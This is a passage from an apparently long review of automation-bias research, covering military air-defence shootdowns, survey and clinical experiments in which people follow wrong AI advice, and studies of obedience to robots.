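The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics faulted the Army's training for "rote drills". The Navy gave more of the work to people. On Aegis, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and advised sending friendly aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply.

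The contrast is smaller when there is little time. The same manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if they could not quickly get the correct IFF response. A crew following that instruction might well have fired at the Tornado too.

The Navy's approach also failed to prevent a worse disaster. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. CSET presents this as a bias against the automation.

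But the crew may not have rejected the data from Aegis. Ding points out that the display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times during a battle. An engineer on the project had argued for an indicator of the change in altitude, partly because of his own combat experience, but his managers turned him down. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, a sailor who asked for the altitude under the old number made a mistake by trusting a correct reading for the wrong aircraft.

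CSET's comparison shows that the services organised human control differently, but not that these practices caused the errors. It is based on a handful of incidents in two wars and does not include how often each kind of crew caught a mistake by its system.

### Whether "automation bias" explains the shootdowns

CSET quotes a researcher who concluded that Patriot operators showed automation bias, or unwarranted and uncritical trust. The operators did over-rely on the system. But we infer this from their shooting down a friendly aircraft based on the system's classification, so over-reliance cannot also explain why they shot it down.

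Automation bias explains the Tornado shootdown only if a less trusting crew with the same information would have acted differently. The inquiry partly supports this, since a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, and crews with more practice at false alarms might have been more willing to wait. But the crew did check for an IFF reply, and they could not get most of the other evidence. Waiting would also have risked their lives if the missile had been real.

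The published findings do not establish what the crew believed about the system. The crew may have thought it was nearly always right, which would be over-trust. They may also have had doubts but fired because the rules allowed it and they were trained to act quickly. That would be closer to status pressure, with the Army's authority behind the machine instead of a senior officer's. Hawley describes inaccurate beliefs about Patriot's reliability as widespread in the Army, which makes over-trust by this crew plausible but unproven.

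"Automation bias" fits the F/A-18 accident less well. The director's order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, and a clearer display of the mode or a separate approval step for launch could have prevented the accident however much the director trusted the software. The crews who brought their launchers to ready were obeying battalion headquarters, but Hawley gives no indication that they had doubts and kept quiet, as juniors sometimes do under a steep authority gradient.

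The remedies also suggest that trust was only part of the problem. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Hawley thinks the order effectively took the batteries out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain permission. The order replaced misuse of the system with disuse, which did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

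The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question a classification, but it did not lengthen training much. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later operational tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not rehearsed. Teaching crews that the system is fallible does not seem to have been enough to make them good at catching its errors.

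### West Point cadets and the general public

Accident reports cannot show how the same people would have acted on different advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in a May 2025 survey of 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Kahn is also an author of CSET's comparison of Patriot and Aegis.

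Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft under a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each source was described as either extensively tested or still being tested, and whether the advice was right was random.

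Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended. They included only the easier rounds, in which all three features were at least partly visible and participants could check the advice themselves.

| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
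| Switches to wrong AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The public therefore made this error more than twice as often as the cadets. The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often people followed wrong advice because, judging by the numbers of rounds, the denominators include rounds in which the AI was right. The last row comes from a statistical model of only the wrong-advice rounds, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI, and trust in AI. The cadets' rate in that model is still less than half the public's, but it is based on only 20 errors and could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%.

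The cadets' greater skill at the task may explain part of the gap. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by switching to somebody else's answer. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before AI chat assistants were in wide use. The experiment therefore does not show that military training caused the difference.

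The switching may also have had little to do with automation. Across all the advice, the public changed their answers in 12.1% of rounds with an AI and 11.1% with a human analyst, and the cadets in 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's summary of the data gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the exact rates are uncertain. But participants seem to have treated the AI much as they would a person.

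Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure appears to be an artefact of how they coded the responses. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, the public would have "rejected" its advice in about 90% of the rounds where it was right. That is possible only if the count includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. The result therefore cannot show whether cadets are too reluctant to use good advice.

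### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues say that automation bias in that study followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. In their account, people who know almost nothing about AI tend to avoid it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know more judge it better.

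The cadets seem to fit this pattern. They scored 0.41 on a 0-to-1 index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, compared with 0.25 for the public. They were also less inclined than the public to think AI is more accurate than people, although their overall trust in AI was slightly higher (0.61 compared with 0.59).

But within the combined West Point and public samples, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for it. Their model looked for a steady rise or fall in errors with AI background, so it could have missed errors that rise and then fall. Even so, if knowledge of AI protected the cadets, adjusting for it should have narrowed the gap, and Kahn and colleagues do not show that it did. Few people in the earlier study knew much about AI, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both knowledge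 questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

### From a survey to a missile battery

The survey can show whether people abandon their own judgement when a source contradicts it. Patriot crews seldom have a judgement to abandon, because they see the computer's classification first. Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments with camouflaged soldiers suggest that people rely more on an aid when its answer comes first, so the survey may underestimate how often cadets would follow a wrong classification at a console.

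Participants could also compare the picture with a guide and see the features that exposed the AI's error, whereas the Patriot crew received no IFF response from the Tornado and had no wider air picture. The survey had a time limit, but no lives depended on the answers, and mistakes in either direction had equal consequences. At the battery, mistaking a missile for an aircraft could kill the people making the decision. The survey also could not measure omission errors, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct anything.

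The study also left out the chain of command. No officer endorsed the AI, and no doctrine required participants to act on its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standard procedures could lead soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, and suggest studying this with teams.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the source as still being tested. Among the public, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, and giving more weight to a tested source is sensible. The result is still a reason for concern, because the advice in the experiment was equally likely to be wrong under either description. The cadets were responding to an assurance that was unrelated to how accurate the advice was. The Army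 had given the Patriot crews a similar assurance.

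## Doctors given wrong advice by an AI system

Wrong advice also lowers the accuracy of radiologists, who train for years to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), whereas the cadets had only five practice rounds to learn their task. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly.

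### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. The researchers chose the "AI" suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
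|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

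The system's first suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it before it failed, as 18 correct diagnoses did for the Berlin students. Doctors who start using a good system in practice would have a similar experience, but over months. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that they would then meet errors far less often than in 12 of 40 cases. Doctors could be worse at catching rare errors, because frequent errors give people a chance to notice that a system is unreliable. On the other hand, the radiologists might have checked more carefully if a patient's health had depended on their readings.

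The percentages also don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI. The researchers acknowledged this, according to the radiology magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 55% of the images correctly, for example, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 35 percentage points, and right suggestions would have raised it by the other 25 points of the 60-point gap.

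The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. Based on the table, inexperienced radiologists would rate 62% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 71% at the error rate in the 40 test cases. If the system were wrong in only 5% of cases and the radiologists behaved the same way, the figures would be 77% and 80%. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might hardly notice how few of the system's errors its inexperienced radiologists caught.

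### Language-model advice with errors added on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

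Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

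The average over all six cases understates the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's advice was unaltered. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the altered ones, a fall of about 29 percentage points. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

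As in the mammogram research, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice. All the physicians had taken the training course, which Sánchez considers a limit on what the trial can show about training. They made errors despite the course, but might have made more without it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a test of one remedy with 72 physicians trained in AI. Three of the six recommendations they received from ChatGPT-5.1 contained errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which combined the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without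 them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light had an advantage over the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's simulator: it indicated which recommendations to doubt, while the prompt appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike. But the light is a second decision aid, and it can also fail. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into one model's answer more easily than an error they are all prone to make. If they missed a shared error, a green light would make the wrong advice more convincing.

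### Doctors who could not see the wrong suggestion

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors would have reached the AI's wrong answer without seeing it. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and generated possible diagnoses. The study randomized whether the doctor could see these diagnoses.

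When the AI assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who could see them ranked a matching diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Most of this agreement would therefore probably have occurred without the AI's advice, perhaps because the doctor and the assistant relied on the same incomplete history. Seeing the suggestions might explain the difference of 17 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of agreement when doctors saw the suggestions to odds about five times higher.

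The assistant also helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. The benefit may be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the doctors look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

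### Patients' outcomes that contradicted the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two experiments testing whether professional physicians who follow wrong advice learn from what happens to their patients. The physicians decided whether to give a fictitious medicine to a series of invented patients. An AI system had labelled each patient as either highly or barely sensitive to the medicine. After making their decisions, the physicians received feedback from which they could have learned that the labels were wrong.

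All of the patients were in fact equally sensitive. The medicine worked moderately well for everyone in the first experiment and did not work for anyone in the second. Yet the physicians kept trusting the labels in both experiments, and in the second they did not realise that the medicine was useless.

One possible reason is that the labels influenced which evidence the physicians collected. To discover that a medicine does nothing, a doctor has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. Suppose 60% of patients recover with or without the medicine, and a doctor treats 18 of the 20 patients labelled as highly sensitive. About 11 of the 18 will recover, which makes the medicine look effective, and the two untreated patients are too few for a comparison.

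This weakens a safeguard in Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model, in which people depend less on an aid after noticing that it has failed. The physicians had evidence that the aid had failed but did not conclude that it had. Doctors in real clinics usually have worse evidence, because they learn patients' outcomes late or not at all.

### Right answers that became wrong

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a much narrower measure of automation bias. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They counted an error only if an expert had been right alone but was wrong after seeing wrong advice. The rate of these errors was about 7%, while the experts' overall performance improved with the AI.

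The researchers also examined how far the AI's estimates moved the experts' own. A common measure in such research is the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's first estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

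They call this anchoring, giving too much weight to information one has just seen. But they also cite research suggesting that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is independent and well intended, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. By that standard, the experts' average use of the AI was reasonable, but even a reasonable average produces errors when people give wrong advice as much weight as right advice.

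Because the two readings were weeks apart, experts could also have changed some right answers to wrong ones without any influence from the AI. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, gives an idea of how common such changes are. In 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the change went against correct advice.

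Wrong advice can explain at most the other 13 changes. They make up 1% of all assessments, but about 30% of the cases in which the clinician began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The 30% figure is much closer to what most people would want to know about automation bias, and readers can't calculate it from the 1% alone.

### Why the error rates differ so much

The table compares how researchers counted errors in these experiments.

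| Experiment | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with a simulated AI | Accuracy with wrong advice compared with right advice | 37 to 60 points lower |
| AI-trained physicians | Average score when half of the advice was wrong, compared with unaltered advice | 14 points lower |
| Simulated consultations | Agreement with a wrong diagnosis when it was visible, compared with hidden | 17 points higher |
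| Tumour-cell estimates | Right answers that changed to wrong ones after wrong advice | About 7% |
| Ear images | The same kind of change, as a share of all assessments | At most 1% |

The mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong advice, and they include every wrong rating, even those the radiologists would have made without the AI. They therefore overstate the harm unless the radiologists would have done as well unaided as they did with right advice. The pathology figure covers only people who reached the right answer before seeing the AI's. A doctor who looks at the AI's conclusion before the image could therefore make many commission errors that the figure would miss.

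Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review in which doctors in various specialties abandoned right answers at rates of 6% to 11%, close to the 7% in their own study. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% in relative terms. A doctor who is wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% with bad advice, a much smaller change than the falls in the mammogram experiment.

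How often doctors follow wrong advice depends on how hard the error is to spot, as well as on the method of counting, so no single percentage can describe it. Researchers can choose a wrong suggestion that is nearly right or one that is absurd, and a real system's errors fall anywhere between the two. The simulated consultations come closest to isolating the AI's effect, but there were only 260 of them, too few to establish how large that effect is.

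### Findings the aid leaves unmarked

Computer-aided detection, the older software for mammography, marked areas that might be cancer. Several studies had found that it could impair radiologists' performance (Imaging Technology News, 2023). If the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the radiologist may assume the area is safe and miss the cancer, which is an omission error.

Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tested how wrong advice from a current commercial AI system affects people who read mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 sets of mammograms without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers deliberately included many cases the system had got wrong. In 14 it had failed to mark the cancer, and in another 14 it had marked something harmless.

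The median reader detected 71% of the 14 unmarked cancers when reading alone, but only 39% with the AI. The readers examined the same images both ways, so they didn't miss the additional cancers simply because they were too hard to see.

Even in the 14 cases where the AI marked something harmless, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% alone. One possible reason is that a low suspicion score can reassure a reader even when it comes with a mark. In a published example, six of ten readers working alone wanted to recall a healthy woman for further tests, but only two did so after the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 10% and 35%.

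The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. This would make them miss more unmarked cancers and raise fewer false alarms, even if they examined the images just as carefully. All readers worked without the AI first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from other changes between the rounds.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the unmarked cancers, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times per second compared with 0.47). AuntMinnie also reports shorter fixations in these cases (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56), but *Automation bias in action* (2026), the researchers' conference abstract, gives the same two figures for cases with wrong marks. Either way, the changes look too small to explain a loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless, just as some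 of the Berlin students opened the right readings but missed what they meant.

An earlier eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues suggests that AI can both help and harm by shifting radiologists' attention. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. They were more accurate overall. DOTmed, a medical equipment news site, adds that low AI scores appeared to reassure radiologists and let them move faster through normal cases. When a low score is wrong, this faster reading leaves less time to find the cancer.

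The prescribing experiment found that a missing alert can cause omissions outside imaging too. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The check did not measure how many of the missed episodes doctors also missed. No doctor could have discovered the model's failure rate from a few patients at a time, so a doctor who was reassured by the lack of an alert would have had little chance to learn that it was unreliable.

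Omission errors are harder to study than commission errors. A researcher can study commission errors by making one suggestion wrong and counting how many people follow it. Measuring omission errors requires cases where the aid fails to flag something that is present, and a comparison group without the aid, because people also miss things on their own. In cancer screening, it may take years of follow-up to confirm that a woman with no detected cancer was healthy.

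The measure that Rosbach and colleagues used also makes omission errors easy to overlook, because it counts only people who accept wrong advice. These errors are even harder to identify with language models, which almost always produce an answer. If a chat assistant lists three diagnoses and leaves out the right one, a doctor who never thinks of it has made an omission error, but the researcher will probably record that the doctor followed wrong advice.

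### Experience, time pressure and training

In one study, experience protected radiology residents almost completely from wrong AI advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each resident saw some correct estimates and some that were off by at least 33 percentage points.

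Residents early in their training recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The drop could lead to deaths in malignant cases, where the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only ten residents at each level, and the 92% and 48% figures are each based on about 25 answers.

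The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did much worse than these advanced residents, probably because they had to find the evidence in the image themselves, where a suggestion can change what a person sees. The residents read a description in which someone else had already identified the abnormality, and the wrong risk estimate plainly contradicted that description. People in Skitka's written scenarios also weighed the evidence sensibly once they had it in front of them.

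The advanced residents could also tell when the AI was wrong. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in its estimates was 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were wrong. The early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. They seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates but known too little to act on those doubts, so teaching them more about breast imaging would probably have helped more than telling them that AI can be wrong.

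In the pathology experiment, experts with more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Relying less does not always help. In the study of ear images, otology professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When doctors rejected the AI's diagnosis, the professors' final diagnosis was right in only 42% of cases, the senior residents' in 47% and the junior residents' in about 17%. Experience made it safer to overrule the AI, but even professors who did so were wrong more often than right.

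Time pressure is harder to assess because few of these experiments varied it. Rosbach's experts worked under a time limit for half of the images. They gave the AI's advice more weight under the limit, but did not abandon right answers more often. When they did abandon one, they ended up further from the true percentage than they did without the limit. But time pressure reduced their overall accuracy less when they had the AI, so taking it away from busy pathologists could make their estimates less accurate.

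RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output, teaching radiologists how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Instructions about accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots, and AI explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy in an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with a systematically biased AI and 63.9% when it also explained its predictions.

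An explanation may even add to the problem if doctors read it before thinking about the case. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first, especially when a language model's explanation came with it. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction and do not describe how the model reached it, so a doctor who finds one persuasive has not necessarily learned whether the prediction is right.

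### Gains when the advice is right

By the measures available so far, AI helps more than it harms in breast screening. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

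If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI had not marked them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screenings. The rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than the rate without it, so a modest increase is plausible but a large one is not.

This does not contradict the Nottingham result. Suppose that a system marks 90 of 100 cancers, and that radiologists' detection rate for the other 10 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did for the Nottingham readers. They would miss about three more cancers among those 10, but a gain of about four points in their detection rate for the 90 marked cancers would offset this.

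A trial with 685 patients tested AI marking in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with AI marking and 40.4% without it. Neither this trial nor MASAI measured whether fewer people died of cancer.

Doctors may also miss more when they return to working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. If the AI caused it, the doctors may have begun to wait for the AI's marks even when working without it.

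Language models have so far helped doctors less than the models' own accuracy would suggest. Sánchez describes a trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those with ordinary references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians evidently failed to use much of its good advice, and a warning that made them more sceptical could have widened the gap between their score and GPT-4's. Sánchez suggests that AI may help more in screening, because a doctor can check a mark by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. Diagnoses from a better model than GPT-4, which is now old, would be no easier to check.

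Evidence on wrong advice in ordinary care is scarce. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Clinicians caught the rest of the false diagnoses, a far larger share than most of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment caught.

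Doctors at work also face pressures that these experiments left out. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. If hospitals or courts question only the doctors who overrule the AI, following it becomes the safer choice even for a doctor who thinks it is wrong. In an opinion article that Sánchez discusses, Daniel Sokol recommends that doctors be able to justify both accepting and rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it. None of these experiments varied the institution's support for the AI. In another study that Sánchez cites, however, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

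## Robot guides and chat assistants treated as authorities

The doctors in these experiments mostly got advice from software that only displayed a result. Robots and chat assistants can also speak, point, argue and insist, as a superior might. A person who defers to one may over-trust it or feel status pressure from it. The pressure can also come from whoever put the machine there, such as an employer or, in a laboratory, the experimenter.

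### An emergency robot that had just lost its way

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a fire after seeing it make mistakes. Each of the 26 participants first followed the robot to a meeting room, and half of them saw it perform poorly on the way. According to *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech's account of the research, a hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room and drove it in a circle twice.

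While each participant read a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Although the doorway they had come in through had exit signs, all 26 participants followed the robot. With so few participants, the true rate could be as low as 87% overall, and 75% among people who had just seen the robot go wrong, but either would be high.

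The researchers also tried worse failures in exploratory trials. The robot stopped moving in front of several participants, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. They still followed it when the alarm sounded. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not leave the way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only if it made obvious errors during the emergency.

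Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said that people seem to believe robots know more than they really do and never make mistakes, which would be over-trust. The team also suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, participants had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. But a simulation also lacks a real building and a nearby research team, so urgency or authority may not explain the difference.

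The participants may have been trusting the researchers rather than the robot, since the researchers had asked them to follow it and had written "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The security writer Bruce Schneier wondered where the robot would rank among authority figures such as a man in a hazmat suit. A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) suggested that the robot stood in for the person who had told the students to follow it. An experimenter could test this with a robot that participants come across by chance.

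Following the robot to the back exit may also have been reasonable. There was smoke in the corridor, a robot built for evacuations might well have been programmed with another way out, and its getting lost on the way to a meeting room was only weak evidence against that. This defence does not work for the dark room. The headline of the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* implies a comparison with human guides, but the experiment did not include any. It also had no group without a guide, so it cannot show how many people would have used the marked exit on their own.

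### Renaming files for a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) compared a robot with a human in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* Two of the researchers describe the experiment in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants renamed files from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. If a participant tried to stop, the experimenter used up to four increasingly firm prods, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue."

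The prods in the file-renaming study came from Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Half of the participants had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as their experimenter, and the other half had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. 86% of participants continued for the full 80 minutes with the actor, compared with 46% with the robot. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 14 and 13 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

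Participants in this experiment could obey the robot without believing it was right about anything. They knew they wanted to stop, and many reminded the robot that they were free to leave, but carried on. Renaming files was not a mistake, so their behaviour was neither an omission nor a commission error. It is closer to a pure case of status pressure than following the robot in the smoke, where the robot might have had useful information.

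The pressure may not have come from the robot. In the study's cover story, which IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes from the paper, the researchers were helping the engineering department test a highly advanced robot. The paper suggests that participants may have transferred the robot's authority to a person. Some participants continued even though they thought the robot might be broken, which is easier to explain if they wanted to help the researchers than if they respected the robot.

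*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) found that the robot's body made no clear difference to obedience. With a humanoid robot, 46% of participants worked to the end, compared with 38% with a disc-shaped robot and 50% with a computer server that had lights and sounds. Whether the robot seemed to act by itself did not matter either. The researchers suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. But people may also say afterwards that a robot had authority because they want to explain why they obeyed it.

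Studies comparing robots with human experimenters have produced mixed results. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021), civilians complied with a human coach for an average of about 21 minutes and with a robot for less than 10. Military cadets also complied with the human for more than twice as long. But when Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated Milgram's experiment with either a human or a robot in charge, 90% of participants in each condition went to the end of the shock scale. If people take a laboratory procedure seriously, they may obey whether a human or a robot gives the instructions.

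Giving a robot formal power can also make it less persuasive. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which a robot met participants alone while the researcher, Shane Saunderson, watched by camera. The robot tried to change participants' answers in attention and memory tasks, and it was more persuasive when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties.

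### The same advice with a different label

A robot and an actor differ in voice, size and manner, as well as in whether they are human. Changing only the label on the advice removes these differences. In *Do as AI Say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

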